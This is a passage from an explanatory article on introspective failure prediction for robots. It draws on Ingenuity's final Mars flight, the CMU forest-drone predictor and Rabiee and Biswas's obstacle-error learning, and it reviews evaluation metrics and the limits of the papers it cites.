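# Introspective failure prediction in robot perception and navigation

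## What failure prediction means for a robot

A mobile robot uses software called the perception system to turn raw readings from cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors into estimates of the world, such as how far away a wall is, whether the shape ahead is a person, and where the robot itself is. The robot acts on these estimates, but they are sometimes wrong. In robotics, introspection means a robot's ability to judge how reliable its own perception or navigation is at the moment. A failure predictor is a learned model that provides this judgement. It takes in sensor data or the internal state of the perception or navigation system, and outputs a score or probability that the system is about to fail. Given enough warning, the robot can switch to a fallback, a safer behaviour such as slowing, stopping, taking another route or asking a person for help.

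### A helicopter over bare sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, the first aircraft to fly on another planet, stopped flying after a perception failure on Mars. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it for up to five test flights, and it made 72. The last, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the timeline. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began its descent at 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough surface features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and communications had stopped. Images received six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

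Ingenuity estimated its motion using an inertial measurement unit and a downward-facing camera. The inertial unit measured accelerations and rotations, which software summed over time to get position, velocity and orientation. The control system responded to these estimates 500 times a second, according to NASA. Summing is fast, but measurement errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a velocity error of *bt* and a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, so a hypothetical error of 0.1 metres per second squared becomes a velocity error of 1 metre per second after ten seconds. To correct the estimates, software tracked rocks, boulders and ridges from one camera image to the next and added their relative motion to the calculation, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Smooth sand has very few features for the software to track.

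*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone with the usual software chain, in which perception comes first, followed by prediction of how other objects will move, planning, and low-level control of the propellers. Suppose the drone is sliding sideways at 2 metres per second, but perception outputs a sideways speed of zero. The plan calls for a vertical descent, so the target sideways speed is also zero and the controller corrects nothing. The drone hits the ground sliding, even though every stage after perception worked as designed. If perception had output "zero, give or take 3 metres per second", that uncertainty would have been grounds for a different plan. For this reason, *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) singles out overconfident output from one module as the route to catastrophe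 in modular systems.

JPL's most likely account of Flight 72 fits the pattern. In that account, navigation errors produced a high horizontal speed at touchdown, the helicopter struck the slope of a sand ripple and tipped, and the sudden rotation snapped all four blades. This is still a reconstruction, and Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data. Grip also cautioned, according to SpaceNews, that fatigue or unseen damage from the previous flight could have contributed.

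Ingenuity's navigation had shown signs of trouble on earlier flights. In the same SpaceNews report, its chief engineer, Travis Brown, describes navigation as "starting to struggle" on Flight 70. On Flight 71 the trouble triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for. By the time the system responded, the only option was to land, and a soft landing needs a good velocity estimate, which the helicopter lacked.

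### Perception errors and task failures

A perception error is a wrong estimate of the world, such as Ingenuity's false velocity. A task failure is a bad outcome, such as Ingenuity's broken blades or, for other robots, a collision, a stuck wheel or a human takeover. One often occurs without the other. For example, a sideways drift of half a metre per second does no harm 12 metres up in open air, and a robot with flawless perception can still burn out a motor.

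Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, write the perception error as

x̂ = x ⊕ δx, with δx ~ φ(z, y)

Here x is the true state, x̂ is the estimate and δx is the error. The symbol ⊕ means "combined with", which for a simple distance is ordinary addition. The error comes from a distribution φ that depends on the sensor readings z and on any other estimates y that the software takes as input. For example, depth errors might be far larger on a window than on a brick wall. A failure predictor can try to learn φ, or it can predict only whether the error will exceed some limit, such as 20 centimetres. Other predictors directly predict an outcome, such as a crash, rather than the error in an estimate. A predictor's score on one of these targets is weak evidence of how well it would do on the others.

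### Detection, prediction and unfamiliar input

A hypothetical delivery robot that measures depth with two cameras is two metres from a glass door at the end of a hospital corridor and moving towards it. Its software learned from thousands of images of this corridor, including the door.

- A novelty detector, which flags out-of-distribution input (sensor data unlike the training data), stays silent. The scene is completely familiar.
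- A failure detector, which looks for a failure already under way, such as wheels turning while the robot stands still, also stays silent. Nothing has gone wrong yet.
- A failure predictor should sound the alarm, because depth estimates on this glass have been wrong before.

A robot's failure detector goes off when its bumper is already against a door. The detector is correct, but too late to prevent the collision. The next morning, the staff hang paper lanterns in the corridor. The robot's novelty detector fires at once, though the depth estimates are fine and the robot drives through without trouble.

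People confuse novelty with failure more than they confuse the other pairs, partly because a novelty detector needs no examples of failure and so is easier to build. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show what goes wrong when novelty detection is used to predict failure. They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and brightened its test images step by step. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of when an input becomes unfamiliar. If images count as unfamiliar from a factor of 2, a perfect novelty detector rejects about four correct answers for every wrong one at that brightness. It also accepts every error on the original images, because they count as familiar.

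Guérin and colleagues propose a different target, the set D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)} of inputs on which the monitored network is right. Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. An ideal monitor rejects everything outside D. D has a precise boundary, but it is specific to one network. Retraining the network changes D, so a failure predictor tuned to the old version may be wrong about the new one.

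Unfamiliar observations can still help predict failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, which monitors learned policies (models that turn a robot's observations directly into actions). FIPER raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the proposed actions are highly uncertain. Robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes, so requiring both signals caused far fewer false alarms than raising an alarm on either one, and it still predicted 91% of failures.

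Researchers also blur the line between detecting and predicting failures, though some recent work distinguishes them carefully. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its monitor, Sentinel, catches failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train one model to recognise a failure in the current image and another to forecast the risk that a proposed action would create.

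### Scoring a warning

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 short trips with a failure predictor running, and 50 of them end in failure. All the counts below are invented.

| | Trip ended in failure | Trip ended safely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real failures that the predictor flagged, here 40 of 50 (80%). The false positive rate is the share of failure-free trips that it flagged, here 95 of 950 (10%). Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a real failure, here 40 of 135 (about 30%). Most alarms were false, despite the respectable recall and false positive rate, because safe trips far outnumber failed ones.

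None of these numbers includes lead time, the interval between a warning and the failure it warns of. On Flight 72 it could have been at most 12 seconds, counting from the moment the camera ran out of features. How much lead time a robot needs depends on its fallback. A car at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in two seconds, while a slow indoor robot can stop almost on the spot.

An evaluation of failure prediction can be misleading if it ignores how long runs last. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, used the FIPER developers' own tests to compare FIPER with a clock that has no sensors and raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than a set number of steps. On a task called PushT, the clock flagged every failure and only 6% of the successes, while FIPER flagged 98% of the failures and 56% of the successes. The clock did better because successful runs stopped at the moment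 of success, while every failed run in that test continued to the 38-step limit, so a long run was nearly always a failed one. In a further test on 816 new episodes, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending a run, and the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged) rose from 50%, which is chance level, to 96.5%.

Their remedy is to compare only the runs still going at a fixed step, where elapsed time alone predicts failure no better than chance. FIPER beat chance in this comparison on two other tasks, but at no step on PushT. These tests covered policies for handling objects, but the same problem could arise with a navigating robot whose log ends on arrival. Reports of recall for "early warning" should therefore include the lead time and the length of observation.

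### Noisy data and inadequate models

Researchers sort the causes of perception error into two groups. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when the sensor is noisy or part of the scene is hidden. Rabiee and Biswas give two examples: estimating depth in a shadowed area and classifying two flowers that look alike. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, either because its assumptions do not hold for the input or because its training data included nothing similar. A network trained to label outdoor scenes has this problem when the input is an image of a living room.

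More training data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the perception software gets, so the robot has to plan around it. Novelty detectors can detect some epistemic uncertainty but, as Rabiee and Biswas point out, they miss aleatoric uncertainty altogether. For example, a dark, grainy corridor may look exactly like those in the training set, so a detector would not flag it as novel.

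Some failures are hard to classify as either epistemic or a fault in the data. Rabiee and Biswas count errors in depth estimation on textureless objects as epistemic, because the algorithm relies on texture that is not there. By that reading, Ingenuity's trouble over sand was also epistemic, because its designers had assumed flat, pebbly ground. But an image of smooth sand also contains very little information about motion, which seems like a fault in the data. A failure predictor trained on past errors can learn that such images tend to precede bad estimates without classifying the cause.

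### From mine robots to traffic signs

Daftry and colleagues credit the idea of robot introspection to Aaron Morris. His doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007), was about robots that map mines, tunnels and other underground spaces. Morris started from what he called operational uncertainty, meaning ambiguity about the robot's own state while it carries out a task. Unexpected disturbances, failing hardware and software built on false assumptions can cause it. Morris turned to self-assessment after robotics researchers had put great effort into how robots perceive their environment.

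Morris's framework monitored the computational state of the whole robot, with perception as one part among many. A later paper, *Crossing Boundaries*, describes how it merged observations from individual components and the underlying infrastructure into a single data signature. The robot could then locate itself and plan in a "space" of operating modes, much as it would on a map. The framework sat outside the normal flow of data from sensor to motor and observed all of it. Morris ran field trials in flooded, muddy, smoke-filled and cramped underground sites, some of which the robots entered through boreholes.

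A group at Oxford narrowed the idea to perception. Grimmett, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Knowing When We Don't Know*, argued that precision and recall leave out something a robot needs: a classifier should report high uncertainty when it is wrong and low uncertainty when it is right. They measured uncertainty with normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log_c pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability given to class i and c is the number of classes. For two classes, a 50/50 split scores 1 and a 99/1 split scores about 0.08.

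One explanation for overconfidence is that most training methods keep a single model, even though many different boundaries would separate the training examples equally well. The choice of boundary hardly matters close to the training data, where the candidates give similar predictions. Far from the data their predictions differ, but the single model can still be highly confident. A Gaussian process classifier averages the predictions of all the candidates, weighted by how well they fit the data, so the probability moves back towards 50/50 where they differ.

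To test this, Grimmett and colleagues trained five classifiers to tell stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs. All five did so almost perfectly. Then they showed the classifiers other signs, for which both available answers were wrong. Across five such signs, LogitBoost, a single-boundary method, had an average entropy between 0.007 and 0.021, which is near-total certainty. The better Gaussian process classifier ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. On one sign, though, a support vector machine, another single-boundary method, scored 0.255, close to the Gaussian process's 0.259. On traffic lights filmed from a car in Paris, the Gaussian process versions were less confident in their mistakes, but also in many of their correct answers. In a companion paper by Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, a learner with better-placed uncertainty requested more informative labels than a support vector machine did,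 and learned faster.

In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, the journal version that appeared online in 2015, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues first found that better-placed uncertainty leads to better decisions. Their simulated decision-maker could either stop or go. If a needless stop carries a penalty of 1, hitting something carries a penalty of C, and the probability of an obstacle is p, going is the better choice only when p is below 1/(1 + C). With C at 3, that threshold is 25%. The study raised C as far as ten million, where one extremely confident mistake outweighs everything else, and support vector machines incurred enormous penalties.

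Grimmett and colleagues then withdrew much of this in a corrigendum. A calibration flaw had kept the support vector machines from outputting probabilities between roughly one in a million and 0.0025. It had also pushed some values below that gap, which made certain errors appear far more confident than they should have. After fixing the flaw, they concluded that the differences between classifiers were too small to improve decisions consistently. No classifier was both usefully confident and free of catastrophic mistakes on all three sets of road images, and the random forest avoided such mistakes only by assigning low confidence to all its predictions.

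A simulation of two idealised classifiers, each wrong a quarter of the time, supported the principle. One spread its errors evenly over all confidence levels, while the other made them only at low confidence. The second did not incur a higher penalty than the first at any value of C. The goal was therefore sound, but the available classifiers did not reach it. All of these experiments used recorded images or simulated outputs, and no robot acted on the results.

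Daftry and colleagues also objected that the Oxford approach reads uncertainty from the perception system's output, so engineers must work out a new method for each system and must run the system before they can estimate its uncertainty. Recognising a difficult image may be easier than interpreting it correctly, so they trained a second model to judge the camera image directly and tested it on a drone flying through a forest.

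## Predicting failure from the camera image

A predictor that reads only the camera image treats the perception system as a black box. Engineers run the perception system on many images, record how well it does on each one, and train a second model to predict that result from the image alone. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) introduced ALERT, a general tool of this kind. Daftry and colleagues then adapted the idea for their forest drone.

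### ALERT

Each training image for ALERT has a number yᵢ, the vision system's accuracy on that image. If the system labels each pixel as sky, tree, grass and so on, yᵢ can be the share of pixels it labels correctly. ALERT describes the image with 14 standard features, which capture properties such as colour, texture, lines and overall layout. A support vector machine then learns to predict yᵢ from these features. Zhang and colleagues tested ALERT on several vision systems, including one that labelled pixels in a ground robot's images, one that estimated the vanishing points of rooms, and one that predicted how memorable a photograph is. Among the robot's images, ALERT flagged those with strong shadows or bad exposure.

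Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why the information used to predict a vision system's failures may not be enough to train a better system. Some vision systems involve no learning, such as the vanishing-point estimator, which groups the lines in an image by direction. Others have so many possible outputs that knowing an answer is wrong hardly helps to find the right one. The robot's images had 320 × 240 pixels and eight possible labels per pixel, so there were 8^76,800 possible answers for each image.

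The objection is stronger for yes-or-no questions, where ruling out one answer leaves only the other. Even so, a predictor can learn when an answer is no better than a guess, as when a classifier that looks for red objects is given a black-and-white photograph. The predictor may also use features that the vision system ignores. This seems to matter in practice, because ALERT helped less with memorability, where the vision system already used many of the same features.

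Zhang and colleagues also compared ALERT with the vision systems' own confidence, for the systems that had a natural measure of it. The system's own confidence often predicted failure better than ALERT did, and adding the two scores together worked better than using either alone. In another test, classifiers for attributes such as "wearing sunglasses" had to work on categories absent from their training data, and ALERT clearly beat confidence on most of the datasets. But ALERT used the classifiers' outputs as its features in that test, so its predictions were no longer based on the image alone. The 2014 results therefore support using the image in addition to the system's own confidence much more strongly than they support using it as a replacement.

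Zhang and colleagues reported that ALERT could raise a system's points as much as sevenfold, which is hard to believe given their scoring. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −0.5 and no answer 0, and they set the pass mark so that 65% of answers counted as correct. A system that always answers would then earn 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points per image, and a perfect failure predictor would raise this to 0.65, a gain of less than 40%. A sevenfold gain would be possible if 65% of the answers were wrong, so the percentages may have been reversed.

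### The forest drone and its failure score

All of ALERT's tests used recorded images, but Daftry and colleagues built a predictor for a drone that had to act on the result. The drone used one forward-facing camera to avoid trees. Its software estimated depth by comparing successive frames as the camera moved, since near objects shift more than distant ones. This method fails when the camera only rotates, because the shift then doesn't depend on distance. Changes in exposure also cause problems, because the software matches pixel brightness directly. A computer on the ground converted the depth estimates into a local 3D map, checked 78 candidate 5-metre flight paths for collisions, and sent the best one back to the drone.

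The failure predictor used two convolutional neural networks, which find visual patterns by applying small filters across an image. One took in the current camera frame, reduced to 227 × 227 pixels. The other took in optical flow, the displacement of each pixel from one frame to the next, over several consecutive frames. The second network was for detecting motion problems, such as fast rotation, that a single frame may not reveal. A shared layer combined both outputs into a list of features, and a linear support vector machine turned these into a score between 0 and 1.

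The forest dataset was too small to train all of this from scratch, so the team first trained the image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the motion network on about 20,000 video clips of human actions.

To get training labels without marking up every frame by hand, the team mounted a stereo camera pair next to the drone's camera. During data collection, one pipeline estimated depth from the single camera and another from the stereo pair. Each pipeline labelled every candidate path as collision-free or collision-prone, and the team treated the stereo labels as the truth. The training target for image i was the share of paths that the single-camera pipeline labelled correctly:

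yᵢ = (number of paths with matching labels) / (number of paths)

If 70 of the 78 labels match, yᵢ is about 0.90.

This target measures accuracy, so higher values are better, yet Daftry and colleagues write that a high score from the predictor means the image is unreliable. Saxena's master's thesis on the same drone, *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight* (2017), explains the reversal. An image gets the label 1, for failure, if the two sets of path labels differ too much, and 0 otherwise. The networks learn to predict this label, so the score rises as the expected accuracy falls. Saxena does not give the cut-off. Daftry and colleagues describe the final stage as regression, which would suggest predicting yᵢ itself and then reversing the scale, but a high score would still mean an unreliable image.

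A more serious weakness is that the target treats all wrong labels alike. *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor Environments* (2016), a companion paper about the same drone, describes two kinds of depth error. If the software places a tree too close, the drone dodges unnecessarily and loses a little time. If it places a nearby tree too far away, the drone may fly into it. Suppose two images each have 70 correct labels and eight wrong ones, but the errors in the first are safe paths marked as blocked and those in the second are blocked paths marked as safe. Both images have a yᵢ of 0.90, although only the errors in the second could cause a crash.

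The dataset contained 60,000 images from summer and winter, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Daftry and colleagues kept continuous sequences together when they divided the data. This was a good decision, because a random split would have put near-copies of the training images in the test set. At 20 images a second and a flight speed of 1.5 metres per second, neighbouring images are only 7.5 centimetres apart. But according to the companion paper, the training and test images came from the same site, so the results are weak evidence of how the predictor would do in a different forest.

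### The error-versus-failure-rate curve

To evaluate the scores on recorded images, Daftry and colleagues adapted a curve from Zhang and colleagues. The curve shows how much the average depth error falls when the system discards the images with the highest failure scores. Here is an invented example with five images, sorted from the lowest failure score to the highest.

| Image | Failure score | Depth error | Share kept | Mean error of kept images | Mean error with perfect sorting |
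|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 m | 20% | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 m | 40% | 0.40 m | 0.30 m |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 m | 60% | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| D | 0.6 | 2.8 m | 80% | 1.00 m | 0.55 m |
| E | 0.8 | 1.0 m | 100% | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |

1. Sort the images by failure score, with the most reliable first.
2. Keep only image A. The mean error is 0.2 metres.
3. Add image B. The mean error is now (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 metres.
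4. Continue until all five images are in, and plot the mean error against the share kept.

A perfect predictor would sort the images by their true error, which gives the last column. A predictor that sorted them at random would average 1 metre at every point, so its curve would be flat. The closer a curve is to the perfect one, the better the predictor. In this example, the predictor's worst mistake was ranking image E as less reliable than image D. When 80% of the images are kept, this mistake leaves the mean error at 1 metre instead of 0.55 metres.

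Daftry and colleagues give the horizontal axis of their curves a misleading name, "failure rate". They define it as the share of images on which the system withholds its output, but then use it for the share that the system keeps. The curves only make sense with the second meaning, since withholding more of the bad images should lower the error. Zhang and colleagues made the same slip when they defined the "declaration rate" on their original curve.

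The curve is only a partial test of the drone's alarm. It depends only on how the scores rank the images, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and it cannot show whether 0.5 is a sensible alarm threshold. It also measures average depth error, while the predictor was trained to predict the share of correct path labels. A large error on a tree 30 metres away raises the average but does not change the label of any 5-metre path.

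### Comparison with the depth system's own uncertainty

The drone's depth software already produced an uncertainty estimate, the variance of the depth at each pixel. Daftry and colleagues averaged this variance over the image and compared it, as a failure score, with the image-based predictor. The image-based predictor did better on the error curve, and both methods fell between the random and perfect curves.

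They repeated the test with two other ways of estimating depth from one camera, a neural network and the non-linear regression from *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (2014), an earlier paper from the same laboratory. The three methods differed greatly in quality. In *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles* (Daftry, 2016), the master's thesis that covers the same study, the error axis runs to 2 metres for the drone's own method, 6 for the neural network and 16 for the regression. The image-based predictor helped with all three. For the regression, the least accurate method, the system's own confidence did little better than chance.

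This appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that a system's own confidence was often the better predictor. Daftry and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a measure built around particular error modes cannot capture every kind of failure. That may be right, but the image-based predictor also had an advantage. It was trained on 50,000 images with known path errors, while the variance was used without any training to predict failure. The two predictors therefore differed both in the source of their signal and in whether they had been fitted to past failures. A fairer test would compare the image-based predictor with a model trained on the same labels but given the depth map and its variances. Later researchers addressed part of this question by comparing input-only predictors with ensembles, which are groups of networks whose disagreement signals uncertainty.

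Although the variance was too crude to identify bad images reliably, it still helped the planner leave more room around trees. In the companion paper, the planner used it to produce three depth maps: the average estimate, one with everything nearer and one with everything further away. It then chose the path least likely to hit something across all three. This increased the average flight distance by up to 78% compared with using a single depth map.

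Daftry and colleagues also expected to save computation by not running the perception system first, but the saving was doubtful on this drone. The depth software calculated the variance anyway, while the predictor needed optical flow and two extra networks. In Saxena's later version, the camera sent 15 frames a second but the predictor produced only two scores. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone would travel 75 centimetres between scores.

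### Flight tests

In the flight tests, the drone flew at 1.5 metres per second through a forest near Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It was restrained by a light tether, which Daftry and colleagues say was there only to comply with federal regulations. Whenever the failure score rose above 0.5, the drone stopped following its planned path and began an emergency manoeuvre, moving sideways or vertically, without rotating, for 3 seconds until the score improved. It then resumed normal planning.

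The team designed these moves by hand around the known weaknesses of the depth software. Moving without rotating gives the camera the change of viewpoint it needs to estimate depth, and trying different directions can take it out of direct glare. The moves are risky because the drone makes them when its map may be wrong. Saxena notes that a sideways move can cause a collision if an obstacle is right beside the drone. In *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight* (2017), Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert later used a learned model to choose the move.

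Daftry and colleagues measured success by the average distance the drone flew before the safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. With the failure predictor running, this was about 1,000 metres, or 11 minutes of flight. They report that the drone did significantly better with the predictor than without it, and that the difference was larger in dense forest, but they give the other averages only as bars on a chart. The companion paper reports 580 metres for the drone without a failure predictor, but that version also had the three depth maps and a controller that corrected for wind, so comparing the two numbers does not isolate the predictor's effect.

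The text also seems to have swapped the two forest densities. It gives low density as about one tree per 6 × 6 metres and high density as one per 12 × 12 metres, which would make the low-density forest four times as dense as the high-density one. The chart's panels are labelled only "Low Density" and "High Density", so they do not show which figure is which. The 2014 paper from the same laboratory uses the same two figures but gives one tree per 6 × 6 metres as high density. The companion paper and Daftry's thesis repeat the swapped version, so the error probably spread by copying. Daftry and colleagues also do not say which density the 1,000-metre average applies to.

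More importantly, they leave out the number of flights, the total distance and the number of pilot interventions. These figures matter because interventions were rare. The companion paper describes about 2 kilometres of flight in total, which at 580 metres per intervention means three or four interventions. Suppose the flights with the predictor also covered 2 kilometres, with two interventions. If interventions happen at random at a steady rate, a 95% confidence interval for the true average distance between them runs from about 280 metres to more than 8 kilometres. The actual tests may have been longer.

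The experiments also didn't include a drone that made the same emergency moves at random times. Moving sideways gives the camera a better view of depth whether or not the alarm was right, so some of the benefit may have come from the moves themselves. The closest control is in Daftry's thesis, whose flight chart includes a version of the drone that relied on the depth system's own confidence. The thesis describes the image-based version as significantly better, but again gives no numbers for the confidence-based one.

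A later result makes the size of the benefit more doubtful. Saxena flew a version of the drone whose classifiers rarely called for a manoeuvre, and described this as "akin to flying without introspection". It averaged 948 metres between interventions, close to the 1,000 metres that Daftry and colleagues had reported with the predictor. The drone still carried out 37 manoeuvres, and conditions may have differed between the two sets of flights. But the similar distances suggest that differences other than the predictor may explain much of the gap between the 580-metre and 1,000-metre versions.

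### False alarms in the air

Daftry and colleagues do not report how many alarms sounded in flight, how many were false, or how much warning they gave. They could not count false alarms directly because they had no stereo depth to compare against during the test flights. Instead, they looked through the images that had triggered alarms on one flight and identified three groups: overexposed images, images taken while the camera was rotating quickly, and images of open ground, which the predictor had not seen in training.

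The paper describes the overexposed images as correctly predicted failures, but without a true depth map this is only a plausible guess. The case of the open ground is even less clear, because the ground was unfamiliar but had fewer trees to hit.

Distance between interventions is also a poor measure of false alarms. A drone that stops and shuffles sideways every few seconds will take much longer to cross the forest, but its score will not drop as long as it does not crash. Daftry openly accepts this trade-off in the thesis, arguing that in safety-critical uses it is better to put up with "ghost failures" than to miss a real one. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends on how many ghost failures there are.

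By a rough estimate from the figures in Saxena's thesis, the alarm would have a precision of at most about 3% as a warning of crashes. The team recorded 825 alarms while carrying the drone on foot through about 20 kilometres of forest, or one every 24 metres. In about 6 kilometres of real flight they recorded more than 300, or roughly one every 20 metres, which at 1.5 metres per second is one about every 13 seconds. Without a failure predictor, the drone had needed a pilot only once every 580 metres, so there were around 29 alarms for every crash that the pilot would otherwise have had to prevent.

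This estimate is crude because Saxena's forest was much denser, with about two trees per 4 × 4 metres, and denser forest probably means more crashes as well as more alarms. It is also a harsh standard for a predictor trained to predict perception errors. Many of those alarms may have been correct responses to a bad depth map that was harmless because the drone was not about to fly through the part that was wrong.

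## Learning perception errors from the robot's own data

The forest drone's predictor gave each image one score, so an alarm did not show which part of the depth map was wrong, or whether the software had placed a tree too near or too far away. Between 2019 and 2023, Sadegh Rabiee and Joydeep Biswas developed predictors that estimate the likely size of the perception error in each part of the image and, for depth, its direction. The training data comes from comparing the robot's estimates with more accurate ones, so nobody has to label images by hand.

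### Two sources of labels

Rabiee and Biswas treat a perception system as a function F that turns sensor readings z and earlier estimates ŷ into a new estimate x̂. Its errors follow a distribution φ that depends on the input. The failure predictor is a second function, specific to F, that approximates this distribution:

φ̂ = I(F)[z, ŷ]

Learning perception errors requires many samples of them, but the robot never has access to the true state of the world. Rabiee and Biswas use one of two substitutes for the true state.

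The first substitute is a better sensor. If a second perception system F′ has a more accurate sensor, and its estimate x̂′ is close to the truth, then the disagreement between the two systems is a sample of F's error:

x̂ ⊖ x̂′ ~ φ(z, y)

For a distance, ⊖ is ordinary subtraction. If the cameras place a wall at 2.6 metres and a laser scanner (lidar) places it at 2.0 metres, the sample is +0.6 metres. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, because the trained predictor runs on camera images and engineers can copy it to the rest. F′ can also be software that is too slow for live use, such as a program that reconstructs a whole scene from a finished recording.

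The second substitute is hindsight:

x̂ₜ ⊖ H(x̂ₛ|ₜ) ~ φ(z, y)

Here s is an earlier time, x̂ₛ|ₜ is the robot's estimate of the state at time s, revised using everything observed up to time t, and H carries that state forward to t. Suppose the robot now estimates that a post is 3.5 metres ahead. Its revised estimate of the distance one second ago is 5 metres, and it has driven 2 metres since then. The post should therefore be 3 metres ahead, so the error sample is +0.5 metres.

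This method assumes that estimates of the past improve as more data arrives. It works for errors that change from moment to moment but can miss constant ones. If the robot always placed the post half a metre too far away, the revised estimate would contain the same mistake and the error sample would be zero.

Training then adjusts the predictor to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution and that of the collected errors. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

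Rabiee and Biswas say that earlier failure predictors needed enough labelled failures before the robot was deployed. That is a little unfair to Daftry and colleagues, whose stereo cameras also produced labels automatically. Rabiee and Biswas mainly add a general method, more detailed predictions, and a plan to keep collecting labels wherever the robots work. Their two systems are simpler than their theory. One sorts depth errors into broad ranges and the other predicts only the size of an error, because both are easier to learn than a full distribution.

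### False and missed obstacles

*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) started with obstacle detection from a pair of cameras. Rabiee and Biswas used a joystick to drive a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, through several buildings and over wet and dry asphalt, concrete and tile. The robot also carried a Kinect, which measures depth with infrared light, as the better sensor.

The main perception system, JPP-C, does not build a full depth map. It checks points on the ground ahead and decides whether the area within 10 centimetres of each one is free of obstacles. The team produced labels from the recordings as follows:

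1. Pick a grid of points on the ground in front of the robot.
2. Check each point with JPP-C, and again with the Kinect.
3. Give the point one of four labels, depending on the two results.
4. Find where the point appears in the left camera's image and cut out the surrounding patch of 100 × 100 pixels.

| | Kinect finds no obstacle | Kinect finds an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras find no obstacle | Correct, clear | Missed obstacle |
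| Cameras find an obstacle | False obstacle | Correct, obstacle |

The recordings covered 1.4 kilometres and about 120,000 frames, which yielded roughly 6 million patches. The data are less varied than they sound, because 120,000 frames at 30 frames a second is a little over an hour of driving, and consecutive frames are on average about a centimetre apart. The team assigned each drive entirely to either the training set or the test set, but both sets included every type of terrain, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar floors.

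A convolutional network takes in a patch and outputs a probability for each of the four labels. Sliding the patch across the image in steps of 20 pixels gives a map of where each outcome is likely. To estimate its uncertainty, the network processes each patch 20 times, randomly switching off about half the units in two layers each time, and takes the variance of the outputs. The map has 49 × 26 positions, so a whole image takes about 25,000 evaluations of the network's final layers.

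Accuracy, averaged over the four labels, was about 90% on all the test patches and rose above 96% when the team kept only the 70% of patches with the lowest uncertainty. The discarded patches came about equally from all four labels, so the improvement did not come from dropping one difficult label. But a robot using this filter would have no prediction for about 30% of the patches and would need another rule for them.

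Averaging over labels prevents a predictor from scoring well by always answering "correct", but it does not measure the precision of its warnings, which could still be low if missed obstacles are rare.

One kind of mistake was less harmful than the accuracy figure implies. Rabiee and Biswas found that when the network did not predict a failure, it still correctly recognised that an obstacle was present, but labelled it as one that the cameras would detect. A robot could catch this mistake by comparing the label with JPP-C's actual output. If the label is "correct, obstacle" but JPP-C finds the ground clear, the robot has a reason to slow down.

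The predictor also learned errors specific to the system it watched. Rabiee and Biswas trained a second version for ELAS, which matches every pixel between the two images. Both depth systems mistook a reflection on a tiled floor for an obstacle, but only JPP-C missed a plain wall, and the two predictors differed in the same way. The team also grouped the patches where JPP-C was predicted to fail by how similarly the network represented them. The two main groups were glare and reflections, and dark stripes along the bottom of walls. An engineer could use such groups to decide what to fix first, although the team set the number of groups at two after inspecting a plot of the data.

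The 2023 theory converts the four probabilities into a rough distribution of depth error, where the error is the estimated depth minus the true depth. With α as the largest acceptable error and R as the maximum range, the probability per metre of error is

- p(false obstacle)/(R − α) for errors between −R and −α
- p(either correct label)/(2α) for errors between −α and α
- p(missed obstacle)/(R − α) for errors between α and R.

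For example, suppose R is 10 metres, α is 0.5 metres, and the predictor assigns 10% to a false obstacle, 70% to the two correct labels together and 20% to a missed obstacle. The three densities are about 0.011, 0.70 and 0.021 per metre. The result is a histogram with three bars, so an overestimate of 0.6 metres is as likely as one of 9 metres. This is more informative than a single failure score, but too coarse for planning how much room to leave around a pillar.

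IVOA's tests used recordings, so the predictions never changed how the robot drove. *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) later used predicted perception errors to choose routes.

### Visual SLAM and unreliable features

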